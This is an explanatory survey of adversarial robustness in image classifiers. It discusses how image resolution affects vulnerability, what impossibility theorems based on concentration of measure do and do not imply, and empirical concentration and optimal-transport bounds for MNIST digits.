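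In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the effect of image size on vulnerability depended on adversarial training. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 larger ones, with about 80,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, and made smaller versions 128, 64 and 32 pixels wide. They repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on these images, training networks at each size with PGD at a range of strengths. Vulnerability grew with image size under weak or no PGD training, as it had with copied pixels.

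With strong PGD training, all four sizes of enlarged CIFAR-10 images had offered the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. On the photographs, however, networks for full-size images were more accurate at a given level of vulnerability than networks for shrunken ones. PGD training therefore did better than discarding the extra pixels, which suggests that the networks learned features in the fine detail that were both useful and hard to attack. The attack budget was as tiny as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so this may not hold for larger perturbations.

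Two studies with larger budgets had similar results. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaces ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly at zero, with smooth alternatives to improve adversarial training. When a ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative was trained on larger ImageNet photographs, its accuracy under attack rose from 42.3% at 224 pixels a side to 44.1% at 380. With ordinary ReLU, it rose from 33.0% to 36.9%. The paper conjectures that larger images lead to stronger attacks during training and let the network represent more.

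*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained networks only on 224-pixel photographs and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, so larger test images evidently helped only up to a point, and beyond that they hurt. The extra pixels may also have helped by making objects appear closer to the size the network had seen in training.

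Both papers report accuracy under attack, which can rise simply because a network makes fewer mistakes on clean images. The last column below removes that effect by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

| Source and network | Side length | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Smooth Adversarial Training*, ResNet-50 | 224 | 69.7% | 42.3% | 60.7% |
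| *Smooth Adversarial Training*, ResNet-50 | 299 | 70.9% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| *Smooth Adversarial Training*, ResNet-50 | 380 | 71.6% | 44.1% | 61.6% |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ConvNeXt-B | 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 74.0% |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ConvNeXt-B | 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 74.5% |

The share of correct answers that stay correct under attack hardly changes, so most of the benefit of higher resolution was better recognition in general. This differs greatly from the steep decline on VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB, plausibly because a fixed ℓ∞ training budget, unlike a fixed ℓ2 reach, does not shrink per pixel as images grow.

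### Digits and photographs with the same number of pixels

Datasets with nearly the same number of pixel values can differ greatly in how easy they are to attack, which suggests that resolution is not the main cause of vulnerability. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56, which have 3,136 pixel values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. Fooling the CIFAR-10 networks took much smaller ℓ2 perturbations than fooling the MNIST networks, with or without adversarial training.

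A difference in scale does not explain this. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random photographs are roughly 20 apart in ℓ2, about as far apart as two MNIST digits of different classes at 56 by 56 pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the gap to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, and digits of one class vary in only a few ways. Photographs of one class vary in many more, so they spread through more of the space of possible images. The researchers suspect that this lowers the robustness that any classifier could reach on CIFAR-10. Their experiment cannot confirm it, because it compares trained networks, and those for photographs may simply be further from their limit. It does show that the number of pixels is a poor predictor of vulnerability across datasets. (The enlarged digits also hold only 784 distinct values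 each, so the two datasets are equal only in how many values an attacker can change.)

Kunhardt and colleagues also found that their MNIST networks withstood attack better than their CIFAR-10 networks. They had matched the datasets the other way round, enlarging the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copying them into three colour channels so that they could train identical networks on both datasets from the same starting weights. In preliminary tests, the converted digits were slightly easier to attack than the originals, but the network had changed too.

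One experiment blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the task. Some networks learned to identify the digit in these blends, and others learned to identify the object in the photograph. The digit networks were more robust at nearly every stage of training, although both kinds saw the same sort of image. Robustness therefore depends on what a network has to recognise as well as how many pixels it sees. But digits are closer to pure black and white than most photographs, so the digit was probably still the higher-contrast part of the blend.

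The digit networks were also less robust on blends than on plain digits. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute this to the blends being more complex. Lower contrast may again be part of the reason. Blending halves the difference between ink and paper, and Pan and Zufelt found that halving the contrast of MNIST digits made them easier to attack.

### What finer scans of digits might do

Higher resolution usually adds complex detail to a photograph, such as fur, leaves or the grain of a seed, but a finer scan of a pen stroke mostly gives a sharper edge. Higher resolution may therefore affect digit classifiers less than the results for photographs suggest. Attacking classifiers trained on the original 128 by 128 NIST scans would test this directly, but no published study appears to have done so.

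NIST stored the scans with every pixel either black or white, so a classifier can round each value to 0 or 1 and exactly undo any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5. It can then shrink the restored scan as MNIST's makers did and pass it to an ordinary MNIST network. This classifier would be guaranteed to keep the network's clean accuracy of about 99% at any ℓ∞ budget below 0.5. On the 28 by 28 digits, the best certified accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is 94.00%.

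The scans have this advantage because they record an edge's position with many black or white pixels, while MNIST uses a few grey ones, which are easier to push across a threshold. A fine greyscale scan would keep some of the benefit, since doubling the side length doubles the number of edge pixels but quadruples the total number of pixels. Rounding gives no such guarantee against ℓ0 or ℓ2 attacks.

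## Do the impossibility theorems show that resolution cannot fix the problem?

The impossibility theorems do not show that resolution cannot fix the problem. Several prove that any classifier has adversarial examples for most images drawn from the distribution the theorem assumes. But most of them assume that images are drawn almost evenly from the whole space of pixel values, where nearly every image looks like static. For images like these, increasing the size lets an attacker succeed with less change per pixel. When classes are packed into a small enough part of the space, the best-known theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist at any resolution.

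### Why random images lie close to a boundary

Suppose every pixel of a 28 by 28 image takes a random value between 0 and 1. The 784 values largely average out, so the mean brightness is almost always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A classifier labels an image "dark" if its mean brightness is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise. An attacker can turn a dark image with a mean of 0.49 into a bright one by adding 0.01 to each pixel, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.28.

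On larger images the mean brightness varies less, so the attacker can change each pixel less. But there are more pixels to change, and the two effects cancel in the ℓ2 norm.

| | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 | 112 × 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ℓ2 distance between two random images | 11.4 | 22.9 | 45.7 |
| Standard deviation of mean brightness | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Mean ℓ2 distance to the dark/bright boundary | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
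| The same distance as a change per pixel | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

By concentration of measure, a similar result holds however the cube is divided. If a set fills at least half the cube, nearly all the remaining points lie within a short distance of the set, and that distance does not grow with the number of pixels.

### The theorem for the cube, step by step

Shafahi and colleagues turn this into a limit on all classifiers. Their proof starts with points whose coordinates each follow a bell curve, because mathematicians know exactly which sets expand least under that distribution. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a set contains at least half of the distribution, the points within distance t of it make up at least Φ(t). A set with a flat boundary through the middle expands least, to exactly Φ(t).

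The next step carries the result over to the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a bell-curve point into an evenly distributed point of the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so this step shrinks every ℓ2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. A distance of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as many points as a distance of √(2π)ε did before. For any set A that fills at least half the cube, the volume within ε of A is

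$$\mathrm{vol}(A_\varepsilon) \ge \Phi\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big)$$

A standard estimate for the tail of the bell curve then bounds the volume left over:

$$1-\Phi(z) \le \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-\mathrm{vol}(A_\varepsilon) \le \frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Now take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. At most one class can have more than half, so this covers at least nine of the ten digits. Let A be the rest of the cube, where the classifier gives some other label. An image of class c is safe only if it lies outside A and more than ε away from it, and the safe region has at most the volume just calculated. If the density of class c is nowhere above U, the chance that a random image of the class is safe is at most U times that volume. With at least the following probability, then, the image is either misclassified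 already or has an adversarial example within ε:

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published theorem has 2πε² in the exponent instead of πε². Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed the slip, which seems to come from a tail formula in the appendix that lacks a factor of one half. The team's own project page at the University of Maryland has the right exponent. (The printed version is too strong to be true. At ε = 2, the dark/bright classifier leaves about twice as many points safe as it would allow.)

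With an even density, U = 1, and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%. But a class with U = 1 is spread over the entire cube, so a classifier that assigns at most half the cube to that class gets at least half of its images wrong before any attack. A better example is two classes that each fill half the cube, such as the dark and bright images, because a perfect classifier then exists. In this case U = 2, and at least 98.6% of each class lies within distance 1 of the other.

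### The density bound decides what the theorem implies

For a fixed U, the guarantee depends only on the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. A fixed change per pixel adds up to a larger norm on a larger image, so the guarantee for that change gets stronger as resolution increases. If U = 1 and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, the theorem guarantees success on 56% of images at 28 by 28, 89% at 56 by 56 and 99.7% at 112 by 112.

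But U may grow as pixels are added, because a class spread evenly over a share v of the cube has U = 1/v, and v may shrink. The table gives the ℓ2 norm at which the theorem guarantees that an attack succeeds on 99% of the class.

| Share of the cube that the class fills | U | ℓ2 norm at 28 × 28 | ℓ2 norm at 56 × 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| one half | 2 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| one tenth | 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
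| one millionth | 1,000,000 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| half the range of every pixel | 2 to the power d | 13.2 | 26.3 |

In the last row, each pixel can take only half of its possible values. The norm doubles when the side length doubles, so the change per pixel is 0.47 at both sizes and the guarantee does not get stronger with resolution. A change of 0.47 per pixel is nearly enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so the guarantee has no practical value.

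A much milder restriction is enough to remove the theorem's guarantee at ordinary budgets. At a change of 0.1 per pixel, the theorem guarantees nothing once U grows faster than about 1.03 to the power d. A class whose pixels range from 0 to 0.96 instead of 0 to 1 already exceeds that rate. The restriction can also provide real robustness. These images have a mean brightness of about 0.48, so they typically lie 0.02 per pixel from the dark/bright classifier's boundary, however many pixels they have.

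The guarantee is also weak for ℓ∞ attacks. Adding pixels does not strengthen it, even though an ℓ∞ attacker may change every new pixel by the full budget. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets really do expand this slowly, so the weakness is not a flaw in the proof. For example, consider a classifier that labels an image by whether one particular pixel is above 0.5. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it keeps the correct label on 40% of uniformly drawn images, whether they have 784 pixels or a million. The theorem's upper limit is 45% for any classifier that splits the cube in half.

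### How many pixels an attacker must change

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that does not mention density at all. (They later presented it under the more cautious title *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*.) They call a class "interesting" if it is not empty and contains at most half of all possible images. For grey-scale images of n by n pixels, fewer than a share r of the images in any such class can withstand

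$$k = 2 + n\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{2}{r}}$$

pixel changes. With r = 0.01, the square root is about 1.63. At n = 28, k is about 48, so an attacker who may change 48 of the 784 pixels can move more than 99% of the class out of it. At n = 112, k is about 184 out of 12,544. The count grows with the side length, whereas the number of pixels grows with its square, so the share of the image that the attacker must alter falls from 6.1% to 1.5%.

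The proof treats images as points in a network called a Hamming graph. Two images are neighbours if they differ in exactly one pixel, so the number of steps between two images is the number of pixels in which they differ. For example, there are 16 black-and-white images of 2 by 2 pixels, each with four neighbours. Five of them have at most one black pixel, and these form a class. Changing any one pixel of the all-white image gives another image in the class, but each of the other four leaves the class if a second pixel turns black. So only one of the five images is safe against a one-pixel change.

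For large images, Dai and Gifford rely on an older theorem about how fast sets grow in such a graph. Suppose that, at 28 by 28, 1% of the images in a class kept their label under any 48 changes. Every image within 48 steps of them would then belong to the class. But a set of that size grows more than a hundredfold in 48 steps, so these images would outnumber the class, which is impossible.

Unlike Shafahi and colleagues' result, this limit does not weaken for small classes. Dai and Gifford give equal weight to every image that the classifier labels a 3, including any static. Shafahi and colleagues draw images from the true class, which may be a tiny cluster deep inside the region that the classifier labels 3. Their theorem on changed pixels guarantees that an attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2U exp(−k²/d). For a class that fills half the cube, reaching 99% takes 69 changes at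 28 by 28, and denser classes take more.

### A classifier that nearly reaches the limit

Dai and Gifford show that no proof can bring the count down further, say to a handful of pixels at every image size. Their counterexample is the dark/bright classifier, which adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with half its maximum. The sum for a random image typically differs from this threshold by an amount proportional to n, and changing one pixel shifts the sum by at most 1, so the attacker needs a number of changes proportional to n.

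| | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 | 112 × 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that move 99% of any class filling at most half the space | 48 | 93 | 184 |
| The same as a share of all pixels | 6.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Changes that move half of the dark class | 6 | 11 | 22 |

The two counts are for different shares of a class, so their ratio does not measure the gap in the theorem. The comparison can be exact for purely black-and-white images, where the dark/bright classifier is about the best possible. At 28 by 28, moving 99% of the dark class then takes about 36 changes, compared with 48 in the theorem.

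The number of grey levels does not affect these guarantees, but it strongly affects the ℓ2 norm an attacker needs. If pixels can only be black or white, every change has size 1. An attacker must then change about 11 pixels on average in a dark 28 by 28 image, an ℓ2 norm of about 3.3, and about 45 pixels at 112 by 112, a norm of 6.7. With unlimited grey levels, the attacker can spread the change over all the pixels, and a norm of about 0.23 is enough at both sizes.

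Dai and Gifford prove that no classifier can avoid this loss. For images with b bits per pixel, an ℓ2 norm of

$$\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{2}{r}} + \frac{2n}{2^b}$$

moves all but a share r of any interesting class. For r = 0.01 and the usual 8 bits, the norm is 3.5 at 28 by 28 and 4.1 at 112 by 112. As the number of bits grows, the second term disappears and the limit no longer depends on resolution. Extra pixels and extra grey levels therefore have opposite effects on the ℓ2 norm that an attacker needs, if the attacker has to use the grey levels the format allows.

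### Does the distance shrink to zero?

Dube makes a stronger claim than either of these teams. According to his theorem, the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to change a classifier's answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so it tends to zero as the resolution rises.

The argument starts from the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just under its surface. In d dimensions, a random point in a ball of radius R is on average only R/(d + 1) from the surface. No other shape of the same volume has a larger mean distance, so the ball gives an upper bound for a class region of any shape. When d is 784, a region that fills half the cube has the same volume as a ball with a radius of about 6.8, so its mean distance to the surface is at most 6.8/785, or about 0.009. At 112 by 112, the same calculation gives about 0.002.

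The dark/bright classifier has a mean distance of 0.23 at both sizes, more than 25 times the first figure and about 100 times the second. Both calculations are right, but the smaller figures measure the distance to the whole surface of the dark region, which includes the walls of the cube, where some pixel reaches 0 or 1. A random image with 784 pixels nearly always has a pixel very close to one of these limits, so the nearest wall is only about 0.0006 away. Crossing it gives a pixel value such as −0.0001, so the result is not a valid image. An attacker has to stay inside the cube and reach the boundary between dark and bright, and 0.23 is the mean distance to that boundary.

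Dube states the condition that would rule this out, which is that images of other classes completely surround each class. A class fails this condition if any of its images has a pure black or pure white pixel, because that image lies on the boundary of the image space. Every MNIST digit has hundreds of blank pixels at exactly 0, so every MNIST class fails it.

Shafahi and colleagues' inequality limits the safe volume at each distance. For any classifier that divides the cube into two equal halves, adding up these limits over all distances gives a mean ℓ2 distance of at most 1/π, or 0.32. The one-pixel classifier achieves 0.25, so the best possible mean distance lies between 0.25 and 0.32 at every resolution. It therefore does not tend to zero as resolution increases, although the change per pixel does.

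Dube also defines an image as a brightness function on a square, which a grid of pixels only approximates. The proof makes little use of this definition, though it is a natural one for asking about unlimited resolution. The proof treats each grid as a separate space and gives equal weight to every image in the region. Images drawn this way do not converge to any function as the grid gets finer, because neighbouring pixels remain unrelated however close together they are. Dube uses the fading of fine detail in natural images only to show that their norms grow as √d.

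### Spheres, generators and classifiers that already err

Three other results from 2018 reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues placed their data on two concentric spheres. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, note that Gilmer and colleagues' proof extends to any task with data spread evenly over a sphere. Spheres concentrate strongly, meaning that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any set that covers half of it. By Shafahi and colleagues' version of the bound, 99% of a sphere of radius 1 lies within about 0.10 of such a set in 784 dimensions, and within 0.05 in 3,136 dimensions.

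Mahloujifar and colleagues replace the sphere with any concentrated distribution, but they assume the classifier already makes some mistakes. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong about the altered image, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples by definition. A change of a certain size puts half the distribution within reach of a mistake, and a further change puts nearly all of it within reach. On the evenly filled cube, a classifier that errs on just over 1% of images can be made to err on 99% of them by an ℓ2 change of about 1.9, at any resolution.

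The theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues also applies to any distribution whose pixels vary independently, where changing a number of pixels proportional to √d is enough to cause an error, but the pixels of a pen stroke are far from independent. They leave to later work the question of whether real images are concentrated.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more realistic model of images. It assumes that a generator turns a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve into an image, as many image-generating networks do, and that small changes to the numbers make only small changes to the image. If moving the numbers by a distance t never moves the image by more than Lt, and no class makes up more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images lie within a distance of 2L from an image with another label.

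Whether 2L is small relative to an image's norm depends on the length of the list. Suppose L is 1 once the images are scaled to the same average norm as the lists. With 100 random numbers, 2L is about 20% of an image's norm, and with 10,000 it is about 2%. This percentage does not depend on the number of pixels. If the generator copies each pixel into a 2 by 2 block, L doubles, but so does the norm of every image, so the guarantee stays the same in relative terms. The result from Fawzi and colleagues is therefore a reason to worry about more varied images, but not about images that only have more pixels.

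### What the counted images look like

Dai and Gifford note that a class filling a large part of the space contains many images that look like random noise. So they exclude classes that fill more than half of it, but this does not remove such images from the remaining classes.

Brightness alone shows how rare digits are among all possible images. A typical digit has a mean brightness of 0.13, while fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰ uniformly random 28 by 28 images has a mean below 0.2. The dark/bright classifier puts a typical digit in the dark class along with half of all possible images. The average member of that class is 0.23 from the boundary, but the digit is at least 10.4 away, and enlarging it to 56 by 56 doubles that distance. Although this classifier cannot tell a 3 from an 8, it shows that a theorem about most images in a class can be true even when the few images that matter are far from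 the boundary.

The limits hold for any rule that assigns labels, so they also hold for people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who either labels each image shown on a screen or leaves it unlabelled. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled images fill less than half the space of possible images, and small changes can turn most of them into unlabelled ones. They accept this conclusion and illustrate it with line drawings. A few thin strokes change relatively few pixels, but they can add a recognisable parachute to a photograph or to static.

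The conclusion is less surprising because nearly all the images the person has labelled would be close to static, with a barely visible shape. Such images vastly outnumber clean ones. A small change could plausibly hide a faint parachute. The theorem is still consistent with a person reliably reading every clean digit under the same change.

Fawzi and colleagues cannot dismiss the problem in this way, because their generator produces realistic images. They conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, then no smooth generator with a long list of random numbers can describe natural images. They suggest that good models of real images may need short lists and outputs that change abruptly.

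### What each theorem permits

The table shows how far each result supports the sentence "more pixels cannot help".

| Source | Images it counts | Change that is enough | Support for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | a class with density at most U | an ℓ2 norm of about 1 when U is small | only if U grows slowly as pixels are added |
| Dai and Gifford | every image with a given label, equally weighted | a number of pixels proportional to n | yes for evenly drawn images, judged by the share of pixels changed |
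| Dube | every image with a given label, equally weighted | an ℓ2 norm that tends to zero | none for classes that touch the walls of the cube |
| Gilmer and colleagues | points spread evenly over a sphere | a share of the radius proportional to 1/√d | yes for data on spheres |
| Fawzi and colleagues | outputs of a smooth generator | a small multiple of L | none, since pixels do not enter |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated distribution | depends on the concentration | only if the data stay concentrated and the classifier already errs |

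Shafahi and colleagues claim no more than this. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. They also say that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, though they suspect that the limits for complex images are worse than people expect. In their theorem on enlarged digits, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the added pixels.

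They also discuss ways around the guarantee. A classifier could answer "don't know" for most of the cube, but an attacker could then push images into that region, as happens to the person in Dai and Gifford's room. Finding an adversarial example might also take too much computation, even if one exists.

Another way to escape the theorem is for the images to lie on a surface with no volume, which makes U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel and then apply the theorem to the noisy images. The theorem then applies, but its guarantee is weak. Noise of up to 0.1 in either direction spreads a single image over a cube of side 0.2, with a density of 5 to the power d, and the theorem then needs a change of about 0.7 per pixel. A class contains many images, which lowers the density, but far too little to matter if the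 images vary in only a few dozen directions.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any class whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. The theory then proves neither that adversarial examples must exist nor that they can be avoided.

### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not closed this gap. *Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) describes a literature in which some papers prove that every classifier is open to attack and others show routes to provable robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the sphere results "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

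Several newer theorems, like Daniely's on untrained networks, cover only certain kinds of classifier. In February 2026 the University of Iowa announced a mathematical explanation of why deep neural networks are fragile on high-dimensional data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than they would need just to fit the data. Under a limit of that kind, larger models could still be more stable.

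*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) also belongs to this line of work, and it states the underlying assumption in a form that makes the role of pixels clear. Take any measurement f on images that changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance. The data satisfy the assumption, called isoperimetry, with constant c if

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(X)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

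If c stays fixed while d grows, every smooth measurement becomes almost constant across the data, and the classes become hard to separate. The paper notes that a smooth transformation of such data preserves the property with a different constant, which is close to what Fawzi and colleagues assume about their generator. But copying pixels does not make the data more concentrated. Copying each pixel into a b by b block and rescaling the images to their old norm leaves all the distances between them unchanged, so c has to grow by a factor of b², as fast as d. The paper allows for an "effective" dimension in place of the pixel count.

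*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a theorem in the opposite direction for classifiers that add random noise to many copies of an image and return the most common label. The ℓ2 change such a classifier provably withstands, called its certified radius, is proportional to the noise level it can tolerate. When the side length doubles, averaging each 2 by 2 block halves the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice as much noise on the large image and still recognise the content equally well. Its certified radius therefore doubles, which keeps the certified change per pixel the same. The argument relies on neighbouring pixels showing parts of the same object, which they don't in evenly drawn images.

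## Do MNIST digits meet the assumptions of those theorems?

MNIST digits do not meet the assumptions of the theorems that might have ruled out robust digit classifiers. Those theorems assume that images spread through pixel space so evenly that nearly all of them lie close to any region of moderate size. Digits instead form small clusters with wide gaps between them. Measurements since 2019 suggest that, at the usual perturbation budgets, concentration of measure makes very few errors unavoidable for a digit classifier.

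### How fast a region of errors grows

The 2018 theorem on concentrated distributions gives a minimum for how many digits lie within an attacker's reach of a classifier's existing mistakes. That minimum is the concentration function

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\min_{E:\ \mu(E)\ge\alpha}\ \mu(E_\varepsilon)$$

Here μ(E) is the share of digits in a region E, and E_ε contains every image within distance ε of E. A classifier that errs on a share α of clean digits errs on at least a share h(α, ε) under attack. If h is close to 1, no such classifier is robust, but if h stays close to α, concentration barely limits robustness.

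Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h for MNIST with α = 1%, about the error rate of good classifiers. Nobody can check every possible region, so they searched among simple ones. For ℓ∞ attacks, the search has four steps:

1. Rank the digits by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the most tightly packed share q.
2. Sort these digits into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
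3. Widen every box by ε on all sides. Everything outside the widened boxes is the error region.
4. Adjust q until the error region holds at least 1% of the digits.

An attacker with budget ε can reach the error region only by starting from a digit outside the original boxes. With ten boxes and ε = 0.3, the widened boxes left out 1.15% of test digits and the original boxes left out 7.24%. A classifier that erred only outside the widened boxes would therefore keep 92.76% accuracy under attack. For ℓ2 attacks, the researchers built the error region from 20 balls centred on training digits, adding one ball at a time.

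The search may miss the best region, so the true h can be lower than the estimate. The results therefore show how robust a classifier could be despite concentration, but they cannot rule out greater robustness.

### Half-spaces give a much higher estimate

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space contains every image for which a weighted sum of the pixels falls below some threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the half-space grows slowly if the weighted sum varies widely from digit to digit. The researchers took candidate weights from the principal components of the data and kept the half-space that grew least.

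The first test used 30,000 random points from a 784-dimensional normal distribution, where theory gives the exact answer. A region holding half the points must hold at least 84.13% of them when expanded by ε = 1, and the half-space found in this test held 84.18%. The box method found no useful region.

The table shows the hypothetical MNIST classifiers' accuracy under attack beside the certified accuracy of the networks Melis and colleagues trained.

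| ℓ∞ budget | Hypothetical classifier, boxes | Hypothetical classifier, half-spaces | Trained networks, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.36% | 98.65% | 98.53% |
| 0.2 | 94.11% | 98.48% | – |
| 0.3 | 92.76% | 98.25% | 93.98% |
| 0.4 | 90.08% | 98.02% | – |

Even at a budget of 0.4, concentration need not raise a classifier's error rate by more than about one percentage point. This is probably partly because MNIST's pixels are nearly binary. If an error region contains the digits in which one pixel is above 0.9, lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds only the few digits in which that pixel is between 0.6 and 0.9.

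Trained networks now have lower error under attack than the box estimates. At 0.3, the certified network misclassifies 1.15% of clean digits, the same share as the box region, and at most 6.02% under attack. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the 10.70% error under attack of Mądry and colleagues' network with an estimated minimum of 8.28%, and concluded that the network was close to the best possible. The half-space result and the later networks show that it was not.

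For ℓ2 attacks, the digits are very different from evenly spread images. The third column below shows the result of applying the inequality behind the cube theorem to a classifier with a 1% error rate.

| ℓ2 budget | Hypothetical classifier for MNIST, balls | Most accuracy possible on the evenly filled cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 97.81% | 5% |
| 3.16 | 95.85% | under 0.01% |
| 4.74 | 89.91% | under 0.01% |

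Trained classifiers fall much further short of the estimates in ℓ2. At a budget of 1.5, Schott and colleagues' ABS classifier kept about 80% accuracy, while Mahloujifar and colleagues found a hypothetical classifier that would keep 97.88%, a gap that concentration cannot explain.

Another impossibility theorem assumes a different form of concentration, the W₂ transportation-cost inequality. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, notes that MNIST might not satisfy it. The theorem's author ran experiments on MNIST and saw robustness drop suddenly as the perturbation grew. This is weak evidence that the theorem applies, because Mądry and colleagues' network also loses accuracy abruptly just above its training budget, for reasons related to its thresholds.

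### Errors that no real classifier would make

A trained network, unlike a hypothetical classifier, cannot put its errors wherever they do least harm. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that the concentration function does not depend on the labels. It would stay the same if someone relabelled every digit at random.

They illustrate the problem with two bell-curve clusters, one per class. The error region that grows least is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, where images are easiest to classify. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes between the clusters, where an attacker can reach many more images.

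Their remedy is to consider only error regions that contain enough ambiguous images. They score an image by

$$1-p_{\text{label}}+\max_{\text{other}}p$$

where p is the share of people who choose each label. If 90% of people read a digit as its official label 4 and 10% read it as a 9, the score is 0.2. An even split gives 1, and a clear labelling mistake gives 2.

Zhang and Evans applied this to CIFAR-10, for which another team had collected many human labels per test image. The errors of the leading robust networks had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over all test images was below 0.1. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a clean error of at least 8%, requiring an average score of 0.17 lowered the estimated best robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best trained network reached 66%. A similar correction would probably lower the MNIST estimates too, but it cannot lower them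 far at a budget of 0.1, given the robust accuracy that certified networks reach there.

### Pairing 3s with 7s

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) also bounds robustness, without assuming that the classifier makes any errors on clean images. Its argument starts from the fact that if a 3 and a 7 are within 2ε of each other, some image is within ε of both, so every classifier fails on at least one of them under attack.

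They took 2,000 training images of each digit and computed the largest number of such pairs that share no image. If there are M pairs, then every classifier has an error rate under attack of at least

$$\frac{M}{2\times 2{,}000}$$

With 400 pairs, for example, the minimum is 10%. The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The theory also shows that some classifier achieves the bound on the sampled images.

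For ℓ∞ attacks, the minimum error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, at which point an attacker can turn any image grey. So at the smaller budgets tested, hardly any 3 was close enough to a 7 for an attacker to turn both into the same image. For ℓ2 attacks, the minimum error rose with the budget, and so did the gap between it and the error of an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training stopped working altogether beyond a budget of 3.8. This is not surprising, because digits of different classes are typically a little over 10 apart in ℓ2, so the point halfway between a typical pair is about 5 from each.

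A sample of 2,000 images per class tends to make the classes look better separated than they are, because a larger sample would include closer pairs. This matters for a comparison by Bhagoji and colleagues, who found that an attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 budget to reduce the best classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and inferred that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Shafahi and colleagues suspected the opposite. Photographs vary in many more ways than digits do, so 2,000 of them cover a class much more thinly and may be far apart for that reason alone.

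The original method handles two classes and measures loss by counting errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends it to more classes and to losses such as cross-entropy, which are closer to what networks minimise in training.

### Robust classes must be localised

If most images of a class lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension d grows, the class is localised. More exactly, it is localised at rate a if some set S contains at least a share 1 − δ of its images and has a volume of at most C·e^(−ad), for a constant C. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that robustness requires this property. (They call such classes "concentrated", which is confusing, because classes with this property escape the theorems based on concentration of measure.)

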